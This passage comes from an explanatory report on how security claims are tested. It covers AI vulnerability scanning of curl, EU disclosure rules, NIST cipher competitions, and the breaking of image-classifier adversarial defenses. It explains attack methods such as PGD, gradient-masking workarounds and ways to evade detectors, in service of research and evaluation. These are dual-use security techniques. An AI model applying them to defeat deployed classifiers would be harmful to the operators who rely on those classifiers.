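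The same scanner also produced many trivial findings. On November 5 it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The team judged five to be real, all of low severity, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. These 41 reports did improve curl, but many involved combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. Three others were not bugs. The last report had the problem backward, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

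### Whether maintainers can keep up

So far curl has kept up, but the work has put a heavy strain on a few people. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. By November the team had confirmed 81 in 2026, up from about twelve a year not long before. Stenberg was already working 50-hour weeks, and in May he wrote that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. The team cannot simply ignore minor flaws, because another organization can still register them in the international catalog of vulnerabilities. A memory-safe language would have helped curl less than it helped Android, since it would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 flaws.

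Since October 26, 2026, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity on its ordinary public bug tracker, and only serious ones stay private. On daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg explains that over 90% of past submissions were plainly below high severity, and that working in the open lets outsiders check the assessments and the fixes. He concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws. curl has thus partly returned to the full disclosure of the 1990s, but this time the vendor chose it, because the team could no longer spare the effort of keeping flaws secret.

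A large company may instead be limited by how quickly its customers install updates, which it cannot speed up. It can hire more people to write patches, and AI can draft some of them, although Stenberg found that most of the scanner's fixes still needed human work. Anand warns that a model can turn a published patch into a working exploit in 30 minutes, so each fix now puts everyone who has not installed it at risk of attack. Finding vulnerabilities faster protects people with automatic updates but may leave others worse off for a time.

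### Reporting duties under EU law

Disclosure rules were mostly voluntary until the European Union passed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2024. Its first duties for manufacturers took effect on September 11, 2026, according to *Policy Pulse*. A company that sells software or connected devices in the EU must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in its product, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. These reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, not directly to the public. The duty also covers products already on the market.

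The act does not require companies to report every flaw they know of, which would add to the already large number of reports. Its 24-hour deadline applies to flaws that attackers are already using, while Project Zero's 90-day deadline covers flaws that attackers may not have found.

From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to fix vulnerabilities without delay, publish a policy for receiving reports, and provide free security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. A company that finds a flaw in a component must tell its maintainer and share any fix it has written. This could bring some needed help to projects like curl, which many companies build into products without paying for it. It could also bring them more reports, and the act does not require those companies to fund the people who read them.

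## Public competitions to choose ciphers

Unlike curl's maintainers, who repair software already in use, cryptographers can often look for flaws before anyone relies on a cipher, because a cipher is a short mathematical procedure that its designers can publish in full. Since 1997, NIST has run several competitions in which anyone can propose a scheme or try to break one. If someone finds an attack during a competition, NIST can drop the scheme before it reaches the public.

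### How NIST chose AES

IBM developed the previous US standard, DES, in the 1970s. The National Security Agency had advised on it in secret, and many people suspected the agency of planting a weakness. DES also had a short key of 56 bits. In July 1998 a machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours by trying keys one after another.

*Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) describes how NIST chose a replacement for DES. In September 1997 NIST called for a published, royalty-free cipher with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. It presented fifteen candidates from twelve countries at a conference in August 1998. At the same conference, a group that included designers of rival ciphers found an attack on Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry. After a year of public analysis,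 NIST kept five candidates. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

All five finalists encrypt a block of data by repeating one scrambling step, called a round, many times. Nobody found an attack on any full finalist, so cryptographers attacked versions with fewer rounds. Daemen and Rijmen had published the first such attack on Rijndael themselves. The attacker obtains the encryptions of 256 blocks that differ in only one byte, which takes each of its 256 possible values. After three rounds, combining the 256 bytes at any position with XOR, a form of addition without carrying, gives zero.

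A fourth round destroys the pattern, but an attacker on a four-round version can guess one byte of the last round's key, undo that part of the round and check whether the pattern returns. A wrong guess passes this test about once in 256 times, so a second set of blocks usually rules out the remaining wrong guesses. Repeating this for all 16 bytes takes a few million small steps and reveals the whole of a 128-bit key.

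Daemen and Rijmen extended the attack to six rounds, which took about 2^72 encryptions. Members of the team behind Twofish, a rival finalist, helped reduce that to 2^44 and extend the attack to more rounds, though this took far more computation. Some of them also attacked reduced versions of MARS and Serpent. The competing teams had the skill to find weaknesses in each other's ciphers and a good reason to publish them.

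NIST compared the number of rounds attacked with the number in the full cipher. It called the difference a security margin.

| Finalist | Rounds in the full cipher | Most rounds attacked by 2000 | NIST's rating of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 16 keyed rounds, plus 16 simpler ones | 11 keyed rounds, with the simpler ones removed | High |
| RC6 | 20 | 15 | Adequate |
| Rijndael, 128-bit key | 10 | 7 | Adequate |
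| Rijndael, 256-bit key | 14 | 9 | Adequate |
| Serpent | 32 | 9 | High |
| Twofish | 16 | 6 | High |

NIST required an adequate security margin and then also weighed speed and flexibility, and Rijndael performed well on a wide range of machines. If NIST had chosen the cipher with the largest margin, Serpent would probably have won. Nechvatal and colleagues also distrusted the margin as a measure, because a cipher that attracts more attackers will look weaker. They called any estimate of an unbroken cipher's security "largely guesswork". Some commenters wanted NIST to add rounds to Rijndael, but they disagreed on how many, and Rijndael's designers thought it had enough.

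So far the designers have been right. In 2000, the attack on seven rounds with a 128-bit key needed nearly every possible block encrypted and about 2^120 steps. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports the latest improvement, an attack found by the model Claude Mythos Preview that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. It needs 2^105 encrypted blocks chosen by the attacker and about 2^89 steps, and it still reaches only seven of the ten rounds.

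The margin disappeared under a different threat model, in which the attacker can also obtain encryptions under other keys that are related to the secret one in a known way. The best such attack in 2000 reached 9 of the 14 rounds used with 256-bit keys. In 2009 Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich reached all 14. Their attack has had little practical effect, because well-designed systems choose their keys at random.

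### Two bits lost, or everything

A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values. A billion machines, each testing a billion keys a second, would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Cryptographers count any method that finds the key in fewer steps as a break, even if the method is impractical. This gives them an exact goal and a unit for measuring an attack's progress.

In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published a method for finding a 128-bit key of the full AES faster than by trying every key. It takes about 2^126.1 steps, which would take about 3 trillion years at 10^18 steps per second, and the attacker would first have to obtain the decryptions of 2^88 chosen blocks. The attack reduced the security of AES-128 by about two bits, and people went on using it.

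Successful attacks on image classifiers rarely leave a security margin, because they are already practical to run. A designer may report that a classifier still labels half of the altered images correctly, and an attacker with one graphics card may reduce that to zero. The designer also has no equivalent of adding four rounds to a cipher. Researchers can test the classifier against smaller alterations, but that limits what the attacker may do and gives little information about how much computation a successful attack takes.

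When breaks are measured in bits, some are hard to check because nobody can run an attack that takes 2^89 steps. Claude needed about a week to find its AES attack, and two Anthropic researchers, who are not cryptographers, then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, warns in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that even the speedup may shrink once someone works out all the details.

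### The post-quantum competition

The public-key methods that now protect most internet traffic rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers or of a related problem, and a large quantum computer could break them. In 2016 NIST asked for replacement methods for agreeing on a secret key and for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It opened a second call in 2022 for signatures only, because it wanted more variety.

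| Stage | Main competition | Additional signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 82 (2017) | 50 (2023) |
| Accepted into round 1 | 69 | 40 |
| Round 2 | 26 (2019) | 14 (2024) |
| Round 3 | 15 (2020) | 9 (2026) |
| Result | 4 chosen, 4 kept for further study (2022) | Still open |

NIST defined five security levels, three of them by comparison with AES. Breaking a level 1 scheme must be at least as hard as finding a 128-bit AES key by trying every possible key. For level 5, the comparison is with a 256-bit AES key.

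Rainbow was one of two schemes that failed badly in 2022. It was one of three finalists for signatures, and its design dated from 2005. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, Beullens recovered the secret key for the level 1 version with its second-round settings in an average of 53 hours. Attacks he published in 2020 had already weakened Rainbow, but not enough to make a break practical.

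SIKE was broken faster. NIST had kept it for further study on July 5, and before the end of the month Castryck and Decru, in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, broke its level 1 version in about an hour on a single processor core. In SIKE, two people each follow a secret path through a large network of mathematical objects called elliptic curves and publish the curve where the path ends. So that both arrive at the same shared secret, each also publishes where their path sends certain points. Finding a path between two curves still seems to be hard in general, but Castryck and Decru exploited the extra information about the points, using a theorem Ernst Kani proved in 1997 for other purposes. Christophe Petit had already shown in 2017 that publishing this information was dangerous under some unusual settings.

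Cryptographers had no gradual warning that the version of SIKE submitted to NIST was close to failing. Microsoft had offered rewards for breaking two small versions, and in 2021 Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto solved the smaller one using known methods and a great deal of storage. Their result gave no indication of how SIKE would fare against a different kind of attack. A break in public-key cryptography can be as complete as the break of a classifier, and larger parameters gave SIKE little protection. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) gives attack times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for levels 2, 3 and 5. Trying every 256-bit key takes 2^128 times as long as trying every 128-bit key, but moving from SIKE's lowest level, level 1, to its highest made the attack only about 20 times as long.

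Google and Cloudflare had already tried SIKE on some real traffic in 2019. They combined it with an ordinary key-exchange method, so breaking SIKE alone did not expose anyone's data.

The two failures also improved later designs. Ward Beullens later co-designed MAYO, which belongs to the same broad family as Rainbow and which NIST (2026) sent to the third round of the signature competition. SQIsign, which also advanced, relies on the difficulty of finding paths between curves but does not publish the extra points. Its designers made it faster by using Kani's theorem, which the attack on SIKE had relied on. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* mentions research that has raised questions about SQIsign.

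Surviving a few rounds is weaker evidence of security than it may seem. In 2023, Daniel Bernstein, who had entered several schemes himself, found that nearly half of the 69 accepted entries were known to fall short of their claimed security, as were about a third of those that NIST had promoted to the second round.

In August 2024 NIST published three standards. ML-KEM establishes keys and ML-DSA makes signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA makes signatures using only hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for much longer. A fourth standard, based on the lattice scheme Falcon, was still a draft in August 2026, according to Encryption Consulting (2026). In 2025 NIST chose HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. NIST plans to disallow the older public-key methods after 2035, according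 to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*.

### A partial break that was enough

HAWK, another lattice signature scheme, had reached the third round when Anthropic announced an attack on it in July 2026. The attack is still far too slow to use against the versions meant for the public. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) reports that it reduced the estimated work needed to break HAWK-512, the smaller of these versions, from 2^150 basic computing operations to 2^108. NIST estimates that breaking a 128-bit AES key takes about 2^143 such operations, because testing each key takes many of them. The attack therefore moved HAWK-512 from seven bits above NIST's figure for AES-128 to 35 bits below it.

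Doubling the size of HAWK's keys would have restored the lost security, but the scheme's appeal was that it was small and fast. Because security is measured in bits, its designers could see at once that the repair would remove this advantage, and they withdrew HAWK the next day.

Anyone can check this attack on HAWK-256, a deliberately weak version of HAWK that its designers published for others to practice on. Anthropic's code recovers the HAWK-256 key in under four hours on a large server. Green's main worry is that the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would help an attacker, and Claude found one in about 60 hours of work. Experts had missed it in two years of review, which suggests that fewer people had looked hard at HAWK than its progress through two rounds implied.

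In late November Anthropic published a quantum attack, so far only theoretical, on the mathematics behind the lattice standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. At the sizes people use, the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. It beats older methods only at enormous sizes. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that CIRG, a group that assessed the work, wants NIST to standardize more schemes based on different mathematics, even if less efficient.

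### Strong ciphers in weak programs

A competition tests a cipher's design, but most failures happen in the programs that use the cipher. In 2014, David Lazar and colleagues examined 269 published vulnerabilities involving cryptography. They traced 17% to errors in cryptographic libraries and the rest to applications that misused the libraries. Anthropic says the flaws Claude had previously found in such libraries were also programming errors.

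AES had a problem of this sort that the competition missed. Fast programs for AES look up precomputed values in tables, and the secret key helps determine which entries the program reads. Processors fetch recently used entries faster, so an attacker who times the program, or runs another program on the same processor, can work out which entries it used. In 2005 Bernstein recovered an AES key this way and pointed out that NIST's evaluators had assumed table lookups were safe from timing attacks. Dag Arne Osvik, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer then extracted the key of a Linux disk-encryption program from 65 milliseconds of measurements. Processor makers later added instructions that run AES without tables, and programs that use them no longer have this leak.

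### The argument over "provable security"

Most public-key schemes come with a proof called a reduction, which shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve some famous mathematical problem. The scheme is therefore safe if the problem is hard. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first circulated in 2004, the cryptographers Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes criticized how their colleagues used these proofs. They thought the phrase "provable security" implied far more than a conditional proof could establish.

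One of their complaints was that designers often chose key sizes without accounting for the slowdown in a security proof. Suppose a proof turns any attack on a scheme into a method for factoring that takes 2^60 times as long as the attack. If factoring takes 2^80 steps, the proof rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2^20 steps, which a laptop can perform almost instantly.

Proofs can also be wrong. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a widely adopted method of preparing messages for encryption. Several years later Victor Shoup, a strong believer in proofs, found a gap in its security proof. Others repaired the proof for the case people cared about most, though with a weaker guarantee. In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk proposed a key-exchange protocol and relied on its proof to justify omitting a safety check on incoming keys. Menezes, who had helped design the protocol that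 Krawczyk's was meant to improve on, found an error in the proof and an attack that the check would have stopped.

Oded Goldreich, a founder of the theory, replied in a 2006 essay, *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, that it felt ridiculous to have to answer such a charge. He thought Koblitz and Menezes were blaming rigorous analysis for flaws in particular results and in how people read them. In his view, nobody could say what a scheme was supposed to achieve, or what anyone had established about it, without exact definitions and theorems.

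The record of the competitions supports both sides. SIKE's designers had a proof that breaking it meant solving a certain problem about curves. The proof was never refuted, but the problem turned out to be easy. The proof was still useful because it let attackers concentrate on that one problem instead of on every detail of the scheme. Herley and van Oorschot valued proofs for much the same reason.

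AES has no reduction of this kind. Daemen and Rijmen gave mathematical arguments that two standard families of attack would fail against it. For other attacks, people rely on more than 25 years of failed attempts to break it.

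## Image-classifier defenses broken between 2017 and 2020

Designers of image classifiers have also relied on failed attacks as evidence of security, but they ran these attacks on their own work, and most were weak. Between 2017 and 2020, three teams, all including Nicholas Carlini, re-examined 32 published defenses against adversarial examples and got around 30 of them. Leading machine-learning conferences had accepted at least 22 of the 32.

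### How to compute an adversarial example

A classifier gives a probability to each possible label. The loss L measures how wrong it is about an image, and a common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right label. For a photo of a cat, the loss is about 0.1 if the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if it gives "cat" 1%. Training calculates how the loss would change with each of the network's weights and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed, calculates how the loss would change with each number in the image, and adjusts the image to raise it.

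The attacker has to stay within the limit ε. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small color pictures of ten kinds of object, the usual limit is 8 steps on the 256-step color scale. People can hardly see such changes, but their effects on the loss add up. Suppose that changing any one of an image's 3,072 numbers by one step moves the loss by only 0.0005. Moving every number 8 steps in its harmful direction then adds about 12 to the loss, which would cut the probability given to the correct class from 90% to about four in a million. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the loss by about 0.2, so a classifier can cope well with noise and still fail against an attacker.

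In real networks these slopes change as the image changes, so attackers take many small steps and recalculate each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made one version of this procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual test:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, f is the classifier, y is the right label and α is the step size. The gradient, ∇L, gives the slope of the loss for each number in the image. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, because the limit applies to each number separately and the attacker gains by changing every number by the full amount allowed. The projection Π moves any number past the limit back to the nearest permitted value. If the limit is 8 and the gradient keeps pushing a number up from 100 in steps of 2, the number reaches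 108 after four steps and stays there. Attackers usually begin at a random point within the limit and repeat the procedure from several such points.

### How a defense can hide the gradient

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for adversarial examples by following the gradient of the classifier's loss. Many defenses made that gradient useless to the attack without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues called this effect obfuscated gradients and described three forms of it.

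A gradient is called shattered when it does not exist or is wrong. One defense, thermometer encoding, turned each color value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Small changes usually leave the row the same (0.64 also becomes 1111110000), so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran each image through the real encoding to get the classifier's answer, but calculated the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth ramp. This gradient is a little inaccurate, but following it for enough steps still leads to an adversarial example.

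A defense has stochastic gradients when it makes random choices, such as resizing each image by a random amount. The gradient for one random choice is a poor guide to the gradient for the next. An attacker can average the gradient over many random choices to find a change to the image that works against most of them.

A gradient can also vanish or explode when a defense passes an image through many stages, because the gradient is a product of one factor per stage. If 100 stages each halve it, less than 10⁻³⁰ of it remains. PixelDefend, which altered each image to look more like its training images, had this problem. Since its output stayed close to its input, Athalye and colleagues calculated the gradient as if PixelDefend had changed nothing.

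Designers can often tell from their own results that a defense is hiding its gradient. An attack that uses the gradient should do at least as well as one that does not, an attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, and an attack with no limit on how much it changes the image should always succeed. The thermometer encoding paper reported that its strongest model was 80% accurate against an attack with full access to it, but only 67% accurate on images made to fool a different model. The attack with full access should have done at least as well, so it was not working properly.

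### Ten detectors in 2017

Because nobody could make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly, some researchers tried to detect and reject such examples instead. Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tested ten of these detection methods from seven papers. It considered an attacker who did not know about the detector, one who knew how it worked but had to train a copy, and one who knew everything about it.

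Many of the designers had tested their detectors only against weak attacks, such as the single-step fast gradient sign method. Several had used only MNIST, a set of 70,000 grayscale images of handwritten digits that is much easier than CIFAR-10. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed even when the attacker used a stronger general attack without trying to evade them. One that had caught 99% of the images from simple attacks caught 81% from the stronger attack, and it also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

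Carlini and Wagner found that another detector relied on a statistical difference between adversarial and natural images that was specific to MNIST. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and attacks tend to change them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner attacked detectors whose workings they knew fully by combining each one with the classifier into a single function and searching for the nearest image that fooled both. On MNIST, the average distance to an image that fooled the classifier was 2.05 without a defense. Two detectors that relied on extra training raised it to 2.26 and 2.31. Of the ten detection methods they tested, five gave no added protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

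The strongest detector, by Reuben Feinman and colleagues, ran each image through the network many times with random parts switched off and rejected images on which the results varied. Carlini and Wagner designed an attack for it, but the detector caught 60% of the resulting images. They found that their loss function was badly scaled for this defense, wrote another, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the attack needed changes about five times as large as before, but people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner considered random defenses of this kind the most promising direction. If they had stopped after their first attempt, they would have reported a defense that mostly worked, and a designer testing the same defense would have had less reason to continue.

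### Nine defenses from one conference in 2018

Athalye and colleagues published their results days after ICLR 2018 announced its accepted papers. They examined all nine accepted defenses that claimed, without a proof, to resist an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The team defeated six of these completely and one partly, always within the limits on attackers that the designers had set. The table gives the five cases where the gap in the original testing is clearest.

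| Defense | How its designers tested it | What worked instead | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | An attack designed for the encoded values | A smooth substitute for the encoding | 0% |
| Randomly switching off neurons | One step along one random gradient | Averaging the gradient over ten random choices at each step | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Attacks on a small fixed set of random patterns | Averaging over the full range of patterns | 0% |
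| Compressing or rebuilding the image | Attacks with full access, which failed | Averaging, and ignoring the rebuilding when calculating the gradient | 0% |
| PixelDefend | No attack on the whole system, because its designers thought this too difficult | Ignoring PixelDefend when calculating the gradient | 9% |

The paper proposing the resizing defense had dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible." Athalye and colleagues objected to assuming such limits on an attacker's computing. They wrote that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Cryptographers do count the attacker's work, but in amounts like 2¹²⁶, where a factor of ten hardly matters.

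The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which rebuilds an image with a generative network. The attack worked on only 45% of images, all from MNIST. The seventh method detects adversarial examples. Its designers had not meant it as a defense, but they had argued that attackers would find it hard to evade.

The two defenses that held up both used adversarial training, which means training a classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Combining adversarial training with another defense could make a classifier less robust. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but the new attack reduced it to 30%, while adversarial training alone kept 47%. The combined model was trained against an attack that the encoding weakened, so it was never trained on strong adversarial examples.

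### Thirteen defenses in 2020

Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether the adaptive tests that had become common by 2020 were good enough. They chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences to cover different ideas, and reported on all of them whatever the outcome. Twelve protected image classifiers and one protected speech recognition. By the team's descriptions, the designers of at least three defenses had not clearly tried adaptive attacks.

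All thirteen defenses failed, at least in part. These six cases show how much of the claimed accuracy remained and why the first tests had overestimated it. The attacks used the usual limit of 8 color steps, except the attack on ensemble diversity, which used a limit of about 2.5.

| Defense | Accuracy reported | After the new attack | What the first tests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | The gradient was correct only over tiny distances |
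| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Unnecessary logarithms made the gradient unstable |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | The attacks stopped too early |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 44% | The test averaged finished attacks, not the gradient at each step |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | About 50% | 32% | The attack did not average over random choices |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | The loss could rise without fooling the classifier |

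Tramèr and colleagues broke the ensemble-diversity defense, which combined several networks trained to make different mistakes, with almost no new ideas. Its designers had tested it with ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times on each image brought it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back toward the original, reduced accuracy to zero after a few repetitions.

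The error-correcting defense kept nearly 40% accuracy in its designers' tests when the attacker could change every pixel value by half of the full color scale. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every picture into the same plain gray, so no classifier of ten kinds of object could do better than 10%. The attack must have been failing, but the designers took the falling accuracy in their chart as proof that they had not hidden the gradient.

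In another case, the designers wrote their own version of PGD and deliberately left out the sign function. When a classifier is very confident, its gradient can be around 0.00001, so without the sign function the attack barely changed the image.

Tramèr and colleagues considered the work on asymmetrical adversarial training careful and at first expected the defense to survive. It used a separate detector for each label. The attack in the original evaluation tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors at once, though it only had to fool one, so it wasted much of the small change it was allowed to make to the image. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one label at a time.

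Known techniques were enough to break all thirteen defenses, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the problem was how people used those techniques. Designers often took an attack that had broken an earlier defense and didn't adapt it to their own. The team warned against treating their attacks as a new checklist, because for any particular attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but is still insecure.

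### Scoring each image by its worst attack

A designer who runs several attacks also has to combine the results correctly. Suppose a classifier labels three images correctly when it is not under attack. Attack A fools it on images 1 and 2, and attack B fools it on image 3, so its accuracy is 1/3 against A and 2/3 against B. A designer who reports the result for the strongest attack will report 1/3. But an attacker can use A on the first two images and B on the third, which reduces the accuracy to 0.

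Athalye and colleagues recommended taking the worst result for each image across all attacks, then averaging over the images. The usual practice was to average over the images for each attack and then take the lowest average. The recommended score is never higher than the usual one, and it is lower whenever different attacks succeed on different images.

In 2019 Carlini and several other researchers who had broken or built defenses published a guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Its checklist for designers includes running adaptive attacks, using attacks of different kinds and checking that each one has converged. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, turned part of this advice into a program, AutoAttack. It runs four attacks: two improved versions of PGD, one that looks for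 the smallest successful change, and one that needs no gradient. It counts a classifier as robust on an image only if all four fail. Users do not choose the step size or other settings, so they cannot weaken the attacks by choosing badly.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) then used AutoAttack to rank more than 120 classifiers on a public leaderboard. It reported that AutoAttack had given lower accuracy than the original papers in almost all the cases where it was tried. Researchers still use AutoAttack for other purposes. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a study of how models leak training data, measured robustness by running AutoAttack on 1,024 images per model.

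AutoAttack is a good minimum test, but it cannot replace an attacker who studies the defense. Croce and Hein had tried it on four of the thirteen defenses from 2020, and it only partly broke two of those four, which Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It also does not work directly on defenses that reject suspicious images.

### What survived

In adversarial training, the program uses PGD on each batch of images to find altered versions that raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those versions. Mądry and colleagues described this as two combined problems, in which the attacker maximizes the loss within the limit and the designer minimizes that maximum. With seven PGD steps per image, training takes roughly eight times as much computing as usual, and it also needs a larger network.

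Adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD) works only if PGD finds something close to the worst image. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were very similar, with no extreme values, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. A much worse image that PGD rarely finds could still exist, so this was not a proof. They also published their networks and invited others to attack them.

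Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier got 46% of CIFAR-10 images right under attack. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claim, and AutoAttack later lowered the figure only slightly, to about 44%. However, the protection applies mainly to the kind of change used in training, and adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered images from about 95% to about 87%.

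The best accuracy under attack has improved a great deal since then. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model gets 75.3% of images right under AutoAttack and 93.6% when the images are unaltered. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of the unaltered images right. The CIFAR-10 list runs only to 2024, so a later model may have done better. Most of the improvement came from larger networks and more training images, many of them generated by other models.

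Bunzel also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. On unaltered images, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories. These gaps are approximate because about half of the 186 comparisons use a similar design, as Bunzel had no published figure for the exact one.

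The best model still fails on about a quarter of the images. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues estimated in 2024 that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off at around 90% however large the models became. People seemed to reach about the same limit, because some of the changes an attacker is allowed to make cause these tiny pictures to look like something else.

Designers have also kept proposing defenses that hide the gradient. In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan combined a network's readings of an image at several resolutions, with added noise, and reported strong results under AutoAttack. Within months a team including Carlini and Tramèr showed that the noise and averaging were masking the gradient, and cut the defense's accuracy to a small fraction of the reported figure. In 2025 Andre Kassis and colleagues re-examined defenses that clean images with a diffusion model,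 the kind of network behind many image generators. They attributed much of the apparent protection to two mistakes already familiar in 2018, which were using wrong gradients and giving the attacker only one random cleaning of each image.

None of these robustness figures comes with a guarantee, which is why some researchers turned to proofs.

### Do real attackers need tiny changes?

In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued that defense papers mostly studied an abstract game with little connection to any particular security threat. Somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. A spammer can send any image that gets the message across and does not have to make imperceptible changes to an innocent one. Gilmer and colleagues had trouble finding a realistic case in which the attacker had to make changes that nobody could see.

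Their criticism matters more because making a classifier robust reduces its accuracy on unaltered images. By Bunzel's averages, robust CIFAR-10 models misclassify about one unaltered image in eight, while comparable ordinary models misclassify about one in twenty. The robust models are therefore worse against an attacker who may submit any picture, because that attacker can look for unaltered images that the classifier gets wrong.

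Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, some of whom worked in industry, supported the complaint with evidence in a 2022 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. Among other cases, they looked at phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial detector based on page appearance. The phishers had used simple tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. The group wanted researchers to consider what an attack costs and to work more closely with the people who run such systems.

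One reply is that research on small changes has purposes other than stopping today's criminals. Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide lists two others, measuring a system's worst-case behavior and seeing how far machine vision is from human vision. A classifier that changes its answer when nothing visible has changed is not recognizing objects the way people do, whether or not anyone exploits it. Mądry and colleagues also presented their limit as a first step and called for better measures of similarity.

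A precise limit also kept anyone from dismissing a successful attack as unfair, because the designers had said exactly how much an attacker could change. A more realistic rule, such as "the picture must still look normal to a customer," would have led to arguments about individual pictures.

The evidence about real attackers also has limits. Attackers tend to use the easiest method that works, so they may turn to gradient-based attacks once defenders block the simple tricks. A company can study only the attacks it notices. And some people do need changes that others cannot see. For example, some artists want AI models to misread their pictures but still want people to enjoy them, and some were using tools that make such changes by 2023.

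These replies justify studying the problem, but not the amount of attention it received. The limit of 8 color steps on CIFAR-10 became popular partly because it was easy to define and compare. A company can learn little about blurred logos from progress on it, and Gilmer and colleagues were right that few defense papers tried to connect the two.

### Who lost anything

Tramèr and colleagues did not believe that any system in use relied on the thirteen defenses they broke. They contacted the designers before publishing, and twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed the results. The earlier defenses were also mostly research prototypes, so breaking them probably exposed few users, if any, and protected few.

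The failed defenses mainly harmed researchers. Designers spent months on methods that did not work, reviewers approved them, and others built on them or compared their own work with inflated results. Designers could have avoided some of this with a day's work by running PGD for 250 steps instead of ten. The researchers who broke the defenses made such mistakes easier to catch and showed that adversarial training deserved further work, though other people produced most of its later gains.

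Users could have lost protection if companies had adopted these defenses. A company that added k-winners-take-all to adversarial training would have gone from substantial protection to almost none. Thermometer encoding and ME-Net would also have left it less secure than adversarial training alone, while the published figures indicated that security had improved.

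## Certified robustness and why it stayed out of use

By 2018 attackers had broken so many defenses for image classifiers that some researchers stopped relying on tests and looked for proofs of robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe this work as an attempt to escape a "cat-and-mouse game" between designers and attackers. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, still say they want guarantees because heuristic defenses are unreliable.

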